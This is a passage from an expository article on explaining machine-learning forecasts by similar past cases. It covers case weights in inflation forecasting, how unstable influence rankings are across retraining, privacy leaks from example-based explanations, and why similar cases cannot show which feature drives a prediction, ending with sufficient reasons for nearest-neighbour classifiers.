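The neural network gave a weight of over 0.2 to the first quarter of 2009 and nearly 0.1 to the last quarter of 2001. Its weights added up to more than 3, which amplified the error. The boosted trees also relied on a small number of quarters, but inflation had been strongly negative in only a few of them, so the trees' forecast was less extreme.

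Ridge regression and the structured network also wrongly gave negative weights to the inflation surge of the late 1970s, as if early 2020 were its opposite, so the surge pulled their forecasts down.

A random forest's weights add up to 1 even if no past quarter resembles the current one. They show how the forest ranks past quarters against one another, but not whether any of them is close to the current quarter.

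Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that an analyst who saw the weights in advance could have removed the implausible contributions from the ridge and structured-network forecasts, and that neither would then have predicted deflation. But it is easier to recognize implausible contributions in hindsight. One quarter earlier, the boosted trees had predicted the fall in inflation very accurately, relying mainly on the last quarter of 2008 and the first quarters of 2009 and 2015. An analyst who had ruled out the financial crisis as a precedent would have made that forecast less accurate.

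### Duplicates, large groups and wrong labels

Suppose a copying error puts the 31-degree day into the electricity data three times. A k-NN model with k = 4 would use all three copies and the 29-degree day. Its forecast would rise from 50 to 50.5, and the explanation would list four cases that come from only two days.

Even when the data contain no errors, the similar cases found for a member of a small group can come mostly from a larger group. If a lender has a thousand city applicants on file for every village applicant, the past applicants most similar to a villager will probably live in the city, unless the similarity measure gives location a lot of weight. These city applicants are poor evidence about the villager if villagers repay their loans at a different rate from city residents with the same income.

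Wrong outcomes in the training sample are sometimes easy to spot. If someone had typed 94 instead of 49 for the demand on the 29-degree day, the k-NN forecast would be 72.5, and the explanation would show the suspicious 94 next to a demand of 51. A neural network might fit the other days well enough to keep forecasting about 50. The similar days listed would then not match a good forecast, and a reader might wrongly blame the network.

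Wrong labels may also partly explain why influence functions keep selecting the same few records. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that a few unusual records, especially mislabelled ones on the border between classes, strongly influenced most of the input space. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about current example-based methods in general. But it advises against always deleting the outliers, because an unusual record may be the right explanation for a similarly unusual query.

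### Retraining on the same records

Training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the records are random. A similarity measure that uses the network can therefore rank the records differently for each network.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much the ranking of influential training images changes when a network is retrained. They trained small image classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images. For each of 200 test images, they ranked the training images with one network, ranked them again with a retrained one, and compared the top 10 per cent of each ranking. The table gives the average percentage of images that the two top groups shared. Unrelated rankings would share about 10 per cent.

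| Measure | New starting weights | New order of records | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 18.8 | 16.6 | 27.4 |
| Influence function | 26.1 | 32.8 | 29.7 |
| Gradient dot product | 59.1 | 81.6 | 76.5 |
| Gradient cosine | 55.4 | 71.2 | 72.3 |

Leave-one-out retraining measures the real effect of removing a record, so a bad approximation cannot explain its low overlap. The effect of removing one of a thousand easy images is probably much smaller than the random variation between training runs. Gradient cosine is more stable, but on a second task, with the letters A and B, its overlap was only 34.6 per cent after a change of starting weights. These experiments kept the training data fixed, and drawing a new sample each time would probably lower the overlap further.

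A ranking can be stable without being good. Raw Euclidean distance would score 100 per cent here because it does not depend on the network. The two gradient measures were also among the worst at finding training records that K and Søgaard had deliberately corrupted. They recommend averaging the scores over several states of the model, which made all the methods much more stable.

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) changed only the order of two training images of the digit 1. One of the images received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. They therefore propose calling a record influential only if the effect of deleting it stands out from the ordinary variation between training runs.

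Other experiments found more stability. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) reports considerably more stable scores for self-influence, which is a record's influence on the model's prediction for that same record. Self-influence helps find bad data but does not explain new predictions. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) ranks the artificial tasks used to train tabular foundation models. Across random seeds and checkpoints, influence had a stability score of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for similarity of representations, so influence is not always less stable than similarity. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, the versions of OLMo2 with 1 billion and 7 billion weights shared 41.5 per cent of their most influential training examples.

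Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, tested whether predictions depend on the neighbours that an explanation would show. For each of 500 test images, they found the nearest training images in the network's last layer, deleted them and retrained the network from scratch. On MNIST the predicted label changed for at most 1 per cent of the images. On CIFAR-10 it changed for 21.2 per cent when they deleted one neighbour and for 19.5 per cent when they deleted 20.

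If the neighbours had been responsible for the predictions, deleting 20 of them should have had more effect than deleting one. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to replace the deleted ones. But retraining alone might change about a fifth of the predicted CIFAR-10 labels, and they report no comparison with retraining on the full training set. The loss also fell for nearly 70 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images after the deletions, although removing useful evidence should have raised it.

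### Checking the distance and resampling

Reporting a query's distance to its nearest training case can also reveal poor coverage, if one compares it with the typical distance from a training record to its nearest other record. In the electricity data, these distances are 1.4 for the four warm days, 11.3 for the 20-degree day and 14.1 for the 10-degree day. The query (30, 70) is 1.4 away from its nearest case, which is normal. The query (40, 80) is 11.3 away, so its explanation should come with a warning.

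A system could also refuse to cite cases beyond a certain distance. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) considers such a threshold as an alternative to always using the nearest case. The threshold is easier for users to verify, because they can check the distance between the two cases they see. To check that a case is the nearest, they would need access to all the other training cases.

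Distances between hidden representations need extra care. The small network described earlier ignores humidity on days of 25 degrees or less, so a cold day with unprecedented humidity would be at distance 0 from an ordinary cold day. Comparing the raw features as well would reveal the difference. (SimplEx, which approximates a query's hidden representation by a mixture of training records, leaves a residual that serves as a coverage check within that representation.)

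Another check is to resample the training data, drawing as many records as it contains, with replacement, and repeat the search. If the similarity measure depends on the model, one must also retrain the model each time. Word-embedding research uses similar methods. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measures stability as the percentage of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two sets of word vectors share. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) describes the document bootstrap, which resamples the texts and recomputes the vectors many times, and notes that this takes a lot of computation. Training on a few different parts of the data, as in *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), requires fewer runs.

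Some change in the list is inevitable. In a large dataset, each record has a probability p of about 0.63 of appearing in a given resample. To find the chance that two resamples have the same nearest record, go through the records in order of distance until one appears in at least one of the resamples. The two agree if that record is in both, which has a probability of

$$\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2}\approx 0.46$$

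So even with a fixed distance and perfectly good data, the nearest record would differ more than half the time.

It is therefore better to look at the neighbours' outcomes and distances than at their identities. In the electricity example, the days at 29 and 31 degrees both appear in only 42 per cent of resamples, but at least two of the four warm days appear in 94 per cent. In those resamples, the forecast stays between 48.5 and 51.5 if the search counts repeated days once. So the forecast of about 50 is fairly stable, even though the days used to make it can change.

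Case weights do not yet have a comparable measure of uncertainty. In March 2026 Goulet Coulombe and colleagues listed confidence bands for the weights as future work. For now, concentration and leverage can serve as rough warnings. The neural network's leverage was unusually high for the third quarter of 2020, at 3.18, and had fallen to 1.36 two quarters later. High concentration is harder to interpret, because the boosted trees' accurate forecast for the second quarter of 2020 was also highly concentrated.

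### Keeping and disclosing the records

To explain predictions by similar cases, a developer must keep the training records and have permission to show them. Dodge points out that many applications fail one of these conditions. The training data for a large language model may be too big to search efficiently, and a customer whose delivery robot made a mistake may have no right to see other people's deliveries. Even with names removed, a combination of birth date, gender and location can still identify a person.

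Nearest-neighbour search can directly reveal a person's outcome to someone who knows their feature values. If they enter those values as a query, the search returns the matching training record at distance 0, together with its outcome, unless the system blocks exact matches. For example, an acquaintance who knew Claire's age, driving experience and monthly mileage could enter them into the insurer's system and learn that she had an accident.

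Shokri and colleagues tested how often this happens with explanations based on influence, which do not automatically rank a record first when it is the query. They trained logistic regression models on samples of 2,000 records from a hospital dataset and from Adult, a dataset for predicting incomes. They also used 1,800 images of dogs and fish. They then requested an explanation for every training record and checked whether it included the record itself. If it did, an attacker would know for certain that the record had been in the training data.

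| Group | Share of dataset | Revealed, 1 record shown | Revealed, 5 records shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, all patients | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| Hospital, children under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
| Adult, everyone | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| Adult, Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 21% | 40% |
| Adult, Black | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| Adult, under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Dogs and fish, all images | 100% | 16% | 24% |
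| Dogs and fish, images with birds | 0.6% | 64% | 84% |

Small groups were often at greater risk, probably because unusual records affect the model more. But the risk does not depend on group size alone. People under 20 were almost never revealed, which Shokri and colleagues attribute to this group's low income being easy to predict from age.

An attacker can also try to recover the whole training set. Random queries soon stop producing new records, because the same few influential ones keep appearing. Shokri and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm to search for queries on which the records already recovered have little influence. They used it to recover nearly all the records in datasets with many features. For datasets with few features, they used each recovered record as the next query and recovered a large part of the data. They conclude that example-based methods "are useful but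 cannot be considered safe".

Later reviews agree about the risk but add little evidence on similar cases. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that displaying influential training points directly breaches the privacy of the training data. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, mostly feature scores and counterfactuals. The kinds of explanation they tabulate do not include plain lists of similar records, perhaps because an attacker has nothing left to infer when the system displays the records.

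Oksuz and colleagues also warn that explanations can reach people who never used the system, for example when a customer shares a report or someone steals it. Limiting the number of queries can slow an attempt to reconstruct the training data, but it does not protect the people whose records appear in a report that has already been shared or stolen.

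## Why similar cases do not show which feature drives a forecast

Suppose the grid operator reads that the two past days most similar to tomorrow had temperatures of 29 and 31 degrees, humidities of 69 and 71, and demands of 49 and 51. The operator accepts the forecast of 50 but wants to know whether the heat or the humidity is responsible for it. The operator can't tell from these two days, because both were hot and humid.

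The difficulty is general, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. A search that compares feature values returns the same list for every model.
2. A search that uses the model's own measure of similarity depends on the model, but many different models share one list.
3. The search picks records because they resemble the query, so they offer little variation from which to learn what each feature does.
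4. Even exact case weights can be identical for two forecasts that different features drive.

### Three models with the same two neighbours

Suppose three models forecast electricity demand. The first adds 20 to the temperature and ignores humidity. The second subtracts 20 from the humidity and ignores temperature. The third is k-NN with k = 2 and Euclidean distance. We assume that each model's search for similar cases uses only the features that the model itself uses, which favors explanations by similar cases.

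| Model | Search compares | Two nearest days | Forecast at (30, 70) | Forecast at (30, 55) | Forecast at (20, 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T + 20 | temperature | 29 and 31 degrees | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| H − 20 | humidity | 29 and 31 degrees | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 2-NN | both | 29 and 31 degrees | 50 | 44 | 48.5 |

Each of the last two columns changes one feature and holds the other fixed, to test whether the changed feature drives the forecast. Lowering humidity to 55 has no effect on the first model's forecast, lowers the second model's by 15, and changes the third model's neighbours to the days at 20 and 28 degrees, which have an average demand of 44. Temperature alone drives the first forecast, humidity alone drives the second, and both drive the third.

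The list does not show whether temperature or humidity is the driver, because it is consistent with both models, T + 20 and H − 20. Adding the rest of the training data doesn't help, because humidity was exactly temperature plus 40 on all six days and both models reproduce every recorded demand.

The list doesn't rule out either model, or even make one more likely than the other. Both models would have produced this list with certainty, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them don't change. An operator who concludes that heat was responsible, because hot days mean air conditioning, is relying on knowledge from outside the list.

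There are infinitely many other models with the same fit. For any number a, the model

$$f_a(T,H)=20+aT+(1-a)(H-40)$$

matches all six days and forecasts 50 for the query. Setting a to 1 gives T + 20, and setting it to 0 gives H − 20. At (30, 55) the forecast is 35 + 15a, so with a = 2 it is 65, and drier air *raises* the forecast. The similar days therefore leave open even the direction in which humidity works.

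The example relied on perfectly correlated features, which are rare in practice, but a short list of similar cases also fails to show which feature matters in ordinary data. A linear model with m features has m slopes and an intercept. Setting one slope to zero leaves m numbers to choose. A list of k cases, together with the forecast, imposes k + 1 conditions. If k is smaller than m, there is almost always a linear model that ignores any chosen feature and still fits every listed case and the forecast exactly. The exceptions arise when the cases happen to line up in the remaining features. The bond-price forest described earlier had 18 features, so a trader who sees the three most similar trades could choose any of the 18 and find a linear model that ignores it but fits those trades and the forecast.

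### Lists that depend on the model and lists that do not

The first premise holds because a search on raw feature values does not use the model. The search would return the same two days even if the model forecast 50 every day of the year, in which case no feature would affect the forecast.

Dodge notes that an explanation can draw on the query, the training data and the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different predictions. Similar cases relate the query to the training data and make essentially no use of the boundary. Dodge contrasts them with sensitivity explanations, which show whether changing one feature of the query at a time changes the prediction. In one example, the model predicts that a person will not reoffend, but would have predicted the opposite if the person had seven to ten prior offences. This kind of explanation does identify a driver, because it applies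 the test in the definition.

The second premise concerns searches that use the model's own measure of similarity, and the lists they return do contain some information about the model. If the operator asked for the days most similar to (30, 55), the temperature model would still return the days at 29 and 31 degrees, but the humidity model would return the days at 20 and 10 degrees, whose humidities were 60 and 50. Comparing lists across well-chosen queries could distinguish the two models. But an operator who can enter a drier day can also see the new forecast, and the forecast's change from 50 to 35 is much easier to interpret than a change in the list.

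Comparing cases by their hidden representations may also fail to show which feature drives a forecast. Suppose two networks each have a hidden layer that passes on temperature and humidity unchanged. One network outputs temperature plus 20, and the other outputs humidity minus 20. Both networks give any particular day the same hidden representation, so a search over these representations returns the same list of similar days from either network for every query. In each network, similarity in the hidden layer depends on a feature that the output ignores.

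In *Case-Based Explanation*, Leake (2022) replies to Dodge by distinguishing four kinds of explanation by similar cases. They differ in whether the search for cases is coupled to the model's reasoning and in whether the system explains why the case is relevant. Leake thinks any of the four can support trust in an answer if similar problems in the domain have similar solutions. Trust in the system itself requires the search to be coupled to the model.

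Coupling the search for similar cases to the model does not by itself show which feature drives the forecast. The searches for T + 20 and H − 20 are both perfectly coupled to their models, yet the operator sees the same two days. An explanation of relevance would help, such as a note that the system chose these days for their temperature. But that note is a statement about features, and the operator could learn as much from it without seeing the days.

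### What a shared value can mean

With a = 2 in the formula above, the model is 2T − H + 60, so high humidity lowers the forecast. Readers of a similar case can conclude the opposite, because they tend to look at what it has in common with the query. If a past day had high humidity and high demand, and tomorrow will be humid too, the humidity looks like part of the reason for a high forecast.

In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) credit David McSherry with the argument that showing people the feature values of the most similar cases may mislead them, because some of those values may be evidence against the prediction. A similar case can share such a value with the query and still have the predicted outcome.

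A later paper by McSherry contains a measure that makes the point concrete. McSherry (2011), in *Conversational case-based reasoning in medical decision making*, scores how strongly a value v of feature a favours a class G:

$$d(a=v,\,G)=\frac{p(a=v\mid G)-p(a=v\mid \neg G)}{\text{number of values of }a}$$

The numerator is the value's frequency inside the class minus its frequency outside it. McSherry's example is a dataset about prescribing contact lenses, with 24 cases and four features. In 15 cases the advice is not to wear lenses. Astigmatism occurs in 8 of those 15 cases and in 4 of the other 9, so its score in favour of "no lenses" is (8/15 − 4/9)/2 = 0.04. Reduced tear production scores 0.40, the highest of any value.

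The scores of a feature's values always add up to zero. Tear production has only two values, so normal tear production must score −0.40. Normal production occurs in 3 of the 15 "no lenses" cases and in all 9 other cases.

Suppose a model advises against lenses for a new patient with astigmatism and normal tear production. The most similar past patient with the same advice might well share both values. A reader could easily conclude that both support the advice, when astigmatism is almost irrelevant and normal tear production is the strongest evidence against the advice in the data. The similarity measure does not reflect this difference. McSherry's system gives all features equal weight, so a match on astigmatism makes two patients as similar as a match on tear production.

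The scores add up to zero, so whenever one value of a feature favours a class, at least one other value of that feature counts against it.

But the score describes the dataset, not any particular model. A network trained on these cases might use astigmatism heavily in combination with age, and astigmatism's score of 0.04 would not reflect this. McSherry's remedy in an earlier system, ProCon, raises a similar concern. According to Nugent and Cunningham, ProCon trained a naive Bayes model on all the data and used it to show the user how each feature value in the case related to the predicted class. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, and other researchers objected that it may miss interactions between them. ProCon's labels would also describe the naive Bayes model even if a different model had made the prediction.

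### The same case weights for different outcomes

Case weights are the strongest kind of explanation by past cases, because the weighted outcomes add up exactly to the forecast. But even they do not show which feature drives the forecast.

Similar cases do not show which feature drives a forecast, because models that use different features can give the cases identical weights. For example, one straight line fitted to the six days predicts demand from temperature alone, and another predicts it from humidity alone. Each day is as far from the average temperature as from the average humidity, so the two lines have the same case weights for the query (30, 70). The weights are 0.21, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.26 for the four warm days, 0.10 for the 20-degree day and −0.04 for the 10-degree day. Multiplying each weight by that day's demand gives the day's contribution to the forecast. These contributions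 are also the same for both lines, and they add up to 50.

Tree-based models have the same problem. A tree that splits the data at a temperature of 25 degrees sorts the six days into the same leaves as a tree that splits it at a humidity of 65. A forest of temperature trees can therefore have the same case weights as a forest of humidity trees.

Linear models have a further problem, which arises even when features are uncorrelated. As shown earlier, the ridge formula for case weights contains no outcomes, so at a fixed penalty the weights are the same whatever the model forecasts. Suppose a shop uses the four days from the discussion of Mahalanobis distance, on which temperature and humidity were not perfectly correlated, to forecast sales of two products. Cold-drink sales equal temperature plus 20, and dehumidifier sales equal humidity. Ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without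 a penalty, recovers both rules exactly.

| Day (T, H) | Case weight | Part due to temperature | Part due to humidity | Cold drinks | Dehumidifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (33, 73) | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 53 | 73 |
| (25, 65) | 0.125 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | 45 | 65 |
| (30, 68) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 50 | 68 |
| (28, 70) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 48 | 70 |

For the query (30, 70), the weights in the second column give forecasts of 50 cold drinks and 70 dehumidifiers. Humidity has no effect on the cold drinks forecast, and temperature has no effect on the dehumidifier forecast. The weights are the same for both forecasts, so they do not show this difference.

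The next two columns show how to recover the missing information by splitting each case weight into 1/4 plus a part for each feature. These parts are also the same for both products, but they give different totals when multiplied by each product's sales and added up. For cold drinks, the total is 1 for the temperature parts and 0 for the humidity parts, so the forecast of 50 is the average of 49, plus 1 for temperature and nothing for humidity. For dehumidifiers, the total is 0 for temperature and 1 for humidity.

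So a linear model's case weights can be extended to show which feature drives the forecast, by splitting them by feature and combining them with the outcomes. But each feature's sum over the four days is just its regression coefficient times the query's deviation from the average, which is the ordinary explanation by features.

In economic forecasting, the repetition is visible in the charts. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that their linear models' weights for forecasts one, two and four quarters ahead are copies of one another, shifted in time (assuming similar penalties). Growth next quarter and growth next year may well depend on different indicators, but the weights cannot reflect this. Nonlinear models adapt their internal features to each outcome, so their weights change with the outcome too. This avoids the repetition, but not the problem with the two forests.

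The newer method in *LGB+* (2026) combines a linear model with boosted trees and splits each past quarter's weight between the two. In a forecast of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates at the end of 2024, the first quarter of 1981 received the second-largest weight, almost entirely through the linear component. The paper presents this split as showing how the model uses a past episode, as well as which episodes it uses. The split does narrow the explanation, because one can inspect the linear component's coefficients. But either component may use any of the features, so the split does not show which feature drove the forecast.

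### Showing the distance feature by feature

One might reply that the similarity measure already contains information about features, so the system only needs to display it. For example, the squared Euclidean distance from the query to the 29-degree day is 2, with temperature and humidity each contributing 1, and the system could print both terms.

The terms of the squared distance show how the system selected a record. At (30, 55), for example, the squared distance is 100 + 25 = 125 for the 20-degree day and 1 + 196 = 197 for the 29-degree day, so humidity excluded the 29-degree day. The terms are useful for a k-NN model because its forecast depends on the selected records, and the next section builds on this. If the forecast comes from a separately trained network, the terms describe only the search for similar records.

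These terms are also easy to misread. A small term means that the record and the query have similar values of the feature, whether or not the feature affects the forecast. If a past day had the same humidity as the query, the humidity term would be zero whether the forecast was T + 20 or H − 20, even though only H − 20 uses humidity.

Learned feature weights are more promising. Nugent and Cunningham give an example with two past cases, one of which is nearer to the query when both features count equally. If the model's prediction is more sensitive to the second feature, weighting that feature more heavily makes the other case nearer, so the choice of case reflects which feature affects the prediction more.

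A reader can't recover the feature weights from the list of similar cases. The models T + 20 and H − 20 would produce the same list, although the first would give temperature a weight of 1 and humidity a weight of 0, and the second would do the reverse. Nugent and Cunningham observe that a similarity measure can contain considerable knowledge about the domain, and that simple systems implicitly rely on the user having it too. If the system displays the weights, then they, rather than the cases, show the user which feature matters, and they come from probing the model with altered inputs.

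The ranking of similar cases can sometimes identify a feature that drives the forecast. In the table above, the days (30, 68) and (28, 70) are equally far from the query by Euclidean distance. Suppose a search with learned weights ranks (30, 68) first. That day matches the query in temperature and differs in humidity, so temperature must have the larger weight, which can't be zero. This identifies temperature as a driver, but only if the reader knows which record came second, knows that the measure is a weighted distance, and trusts that a feature has a non-zero weight only if it affects the model's output. An ordinary list of similar cases leaves out the lower-ranked records needed for this inference.

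### Matched pairs

The most serious objection is that people can learn from comparing cases. *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2004) argues that users gain insight from similar cases with different outcomes. If the data are not noisy, the difference in outcome must be due to the features that differ between the cases.

Suppose the records included a day with T = 30, H = 55 and a demand of 50. This day had the same temperature as the query and was much drier, yet demand was the same. The model H − 20 would have forecast 35, so this one record shows that it does not describe demand correctly. Of all the linear models that fitted the original six days, only T + 20 also fits this one.

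If the model need not be linear, the record is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that uses only humidity could still fit all seven days by forecasting 30 at a humidity of 50, 50 at a humidity of 55, and 40 at a humidity of 60. That pattern would be strange, but flexible models sometimes learn strange patterns.

A day with T = 20, H = 70 and a demand of 40 would be conclusive. It has the same humidity as the query, so a model that uses only humidity must give both days the same forecast. If the model forecasts 50 for one and 40 for the other, it must use temperature.

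Suppose we know only a model's outputs for certain inputs and assume nothing about its form. These outputs show that a feature drives the forecast if and only if two of the inputs differ only in that feature and have different outputs. A model that ignored the feature would have to give both inputs the same output. If there is no such pair, a model that ignores the feature can match all the known outputs, because it can assign the known output to each combination of the other features in the data and any output to the remaining combinations.

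Lists of similar cases rarely meet this condition. The day at (30, 55) would be 15.0 away from the query, farther than five of the original six, so it would not appear in a list of five or fewer. The search tends to return records that are close in every feature, but a matched pair is most informative when its two records differ widely in one. Matched pairs are also scarce when there are many features. With ten independent yes-or-no features, each evenly split, a given record has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the query on nine and differing on a chosen tenth.

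The pair must also consist of the model's outputs. A recorded demand of 40 is an actual outcome, and it is evidence about the model only if the model fits that record. One could check the fit by running the record through the model, but anyone who can do that can enter (20, 70) directly, without waiting for such a day.

Noise is another problem, which the 2004 paper sets aside. Leake points out that car accidents are partly a matter of chance, so similar drivers can have different records. If Claire had an accident and a driver much like her did not, the reason may be a feature on which they differ, something the insurer never recorded, or luck.

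Hüllermeier's analogies, described earlier, can use informative pairs far from the query, because none of the three past cases has to be near it. There are also far more candidates, since his 172 journals provide 172 possible neighbours but about five million ordered triplets. Two journals that differ only by 100 articles a year are a matched pair for the number of articles. But a good analogy only requires that both pairs differ in the same way. If the journals in each pair differ in both citations and articles, it is unclear which of the two made the difference.

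### Regression among the neighbours

If no single pair is decisive, one could fit a regression to the nearest 20 or 50 records. This makes use of pairs that match imperfectly, but it requires an assumption, usually that the outcome is roughly linear near the query.

The trouble is again that neighbours are alike. Suppose daily demand contains random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the estimated effect of temperature is

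$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)\sum_i (T_i-\bar T)^2}}$$

where r is the correlation between temperature and humidity among the records used. The sum of squares is 360 for all six days and only 10 for the four warm ones. Ignoring humidity for the moment, restricting the regression to those four neighbours makes the standard error six times as large. It rises from 0.05σ to 0.32σ, when the effect to be estimated is about one unit of demand per degree.

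Correlation increases the standard error further, by a factor of seven when r = 0.99. In the six-day data r is exactly 1, so the formula divides by zero and the regression has no unique solution, even with more days of the same kind.

A regression on recorded outcomes also estimates how demand behaves, which may differ from how the model behaves. To solve both problems, one can invent inputs near the query, vary their features independently and fit the regression to the model's forecasts for them. LIME does roughly this, but the regression then no longer uses the similar cases.

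### Which episodes and why

Galina Potjagailo of the Bank of England raised the same problem at the European Central Bank's forecasting conference in March 2026, when she discussed the case weights presented by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. She liked the method, which suits policymakers who reason from comparable episodes. But she objected that it identifies "which past episodes matter, but not why". She suggested that finding out which features make a past period similar to the present may still require Shapley values (the quantities behind SHAP) or a model with more built-in structure.

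Potjagailo mentioned the oil price shocks from the war in Iran, and asked whether the 1970s or 2022 would be the better guide. An economist may find the comparison persuasive if a model gives the 1970s a large weight because oil prices are rising, but has much less reason to trust that weight if it comes from an unrelated series that happens to have behaved similarly.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues defend explaining forecasts by similar cases on the grounds that explaining them by features is no better. Feature-based explanations usually measure how the forecast changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. They argue that with 150 correlated variables, the result becomes "nearly meaningless", because it is unclear what thought experiment it describes. Their own application has 1,732 regressors, about seven for each economic series, because it includes lags and moving averages.

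A moving average over two quarters is calculated from the values in those quarters, so nobody can change the latest oil price and hold the average fixed. A model will still return a number for this impossible input, but an economist would struggle to say what the number means. In the electricity example, too, T + 20 and H − 20 give different results only for combinations of temperature and humidity that have never occurred together.

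This defence, however, shows only that single-feature effects can be uninformative in this setting. It does not establish that case weights supply what those effects lack, and the paper presents the two as complementary. One could still test related features as a group, for example by changing the oil price together with all its lags and averages and seeing how the forecast responds. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues themselves list grouping features by prior knowledge among the ways to make such models interpretable.

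The utility would also want to know in advance which model it has, because the two can differ on combinations that have never occurred. If a faulty sensor reports a humidity of 55 instead of 70, the forecast from T + 20 stays at 50, while the forecast from H − 20 falls to 35.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues evidently feel the need for feature-based reasons too, since they offer some. For example, their network and forest gave high weight to the financial crisis of 2008 when forecasting growth in early 2025. In the paper, the authors suggest that the parallel lies in "financial distress and volatile stock markets", but in their policy brief they attribute it to "elevated uncertainty amidst strong momentum in stock markets".

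These reasons are different, since financial distress and strong stock-market momentum do not usually go together, and the case weights are compatible with either. Both texts support their explanation by citing the same two outside studies, which found that financial conditions help to forecast economic activity. Those findings make it plausible that a good model would use financial conditions, but they are not evidence that these conditions led this network to match early 2025 with 2008. The paper likewise explains the similarity to the early 1980s by pointing out that interest rates rose quickly in both periods.

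The explanations may well be correct, and they are fairly easy to test. One could set the financial series in the latest quarter to their historical averages, leave everything else unchanged, and recompute the network's weights. Financial conditions would be part of the reason for the match if the weight on 2008 fell sharply, but not if it hardly moved.

One model in the paper needs no such test because it predicts recessions from a single input, the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates. Any similarity between two periods in this model must come from that gap. However, the model can distinguish past recessions only by how far short-term rates had risen above long-term ones, and they all contribute to its forecast in much the same way.

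## Which features matter in a nearest-neighbour classifier

Even in a k-NN model, where the neighbours alone determine the prediction, a list of them does not show which feature matters. The list explains only the class assigned to the query. Whether a feature drives that prediction depends on the classes the model assigns to other inputs, which may have different neighbours.

Suppose a classifier labels days as high or low demand using k = 1 and Euclidean distance. The query is again (30, 70), for temperature and humidity, and the training data contain only two records. The nearest is a high-demand day at (31, 71), and the other is a low-demand day. If the low-demand day is at (11, 71), the class changes when the query's temperature falls below 21, halfway between the two records, and humidity has no effect. If it is at (31, 51) instead, only humidity matters, and the class changes when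 it falls below 61. The explanation cites the high-demand day in both cases, so it does not show which feature affects the class.

The terms of the squared distance show where the difference comes from.

| Record | Temperature term | Humidity term | Squared distance from the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| (31, 71), high | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (11, 71), low | 361 | 1 | 362 |
| (31, 51), low | 1 | 361 | 362 |

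The low-demand day loses by 360 in both training sets. This margin comes entirely from temperature in the first set and entirely from humidity in the second. The terms for the nearest record alone are 1 and 1, which do not show which feature produced the margin.

Even when a classifier uses more than one neighbour, the list of neighbours leaves out a record that helps decide the prediction. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, point out that a vote between two classes depends on the distance from the query to one record in each class. For k = 5, the winner is the class whose third-closest record is nearer to the query. The losing class has at most two of the five neighbours, so its third-closest record is never on the list.

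The reader also needs to know the metric. If the low-demand day were at (11, 51), both features would matter under Euclidean distance, but only temperature would matter under a distance that gives humidity a weight of 0. The nearest record would be (31, 71) under both metrics.

The full training set, the metric, k and a rule for ties completely specify the classifier. Anyone who has them can work out the class of any input, so the question of which features matter has a definite answer. Finding it is difficult because there may be infinitely many inputs to consider. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) study how hard it is to find two kinds of answer, sufficient reasons and counterfactuals.

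### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the class, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, a set X is a sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) if

$$f(y)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } y \text{ with } y_j=x_j \text{ for all } j\in X$$

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but it is useless as an explanation. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if removing any feature makes it insufficient. It is *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

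Barceló and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features and k = 1. The training set contains all eight combinations, of which (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) are positive and the rest negative. These labels match a burglar alarm that sounds if the system is on and the door or window is open. Feature 1 is 1 if the door is open, feature 2 is 1 if the window is open, and feature 3 is 1 if the system is on.

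The query is (0, 0, 0), and the alarm is silent. The nearest record is identical to the query, so no case could be closer, but it does not show why the alarm is silent.

The set {3} is a sufficient reason, because the alarm stays silent whenever the system is off. {1, 2} is another, because the alarm also stays silent whenever the door and window are both closed. A closed door alone is not enough, since the window might be open, and the same goes for a closed window. Both sets are therefore minimal, though only {3} is minimum, so the question of which feature is decisive has two good answers.

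By the definition of driving used so far, no feature drives this prediction, because opening the door, opening the window or switching the system on would each leave the alarm silent if nothing else changed. A feature drives a prediction exactly when it belongs to every sufficient reason. If some sufficient reason leaves the feature out, changing that feature alone can't change the class. Conversely, if changing it alone can't change the class, the remaining features are a sufficient reason. For the silent alarm, the sufficient reasons {1, 2} and {3} have no feature in common. For the query (1, 0, 1), with the door open and the system on, the only minimal sufficient reason is {1, 3}, and both of its features drive the prediction.

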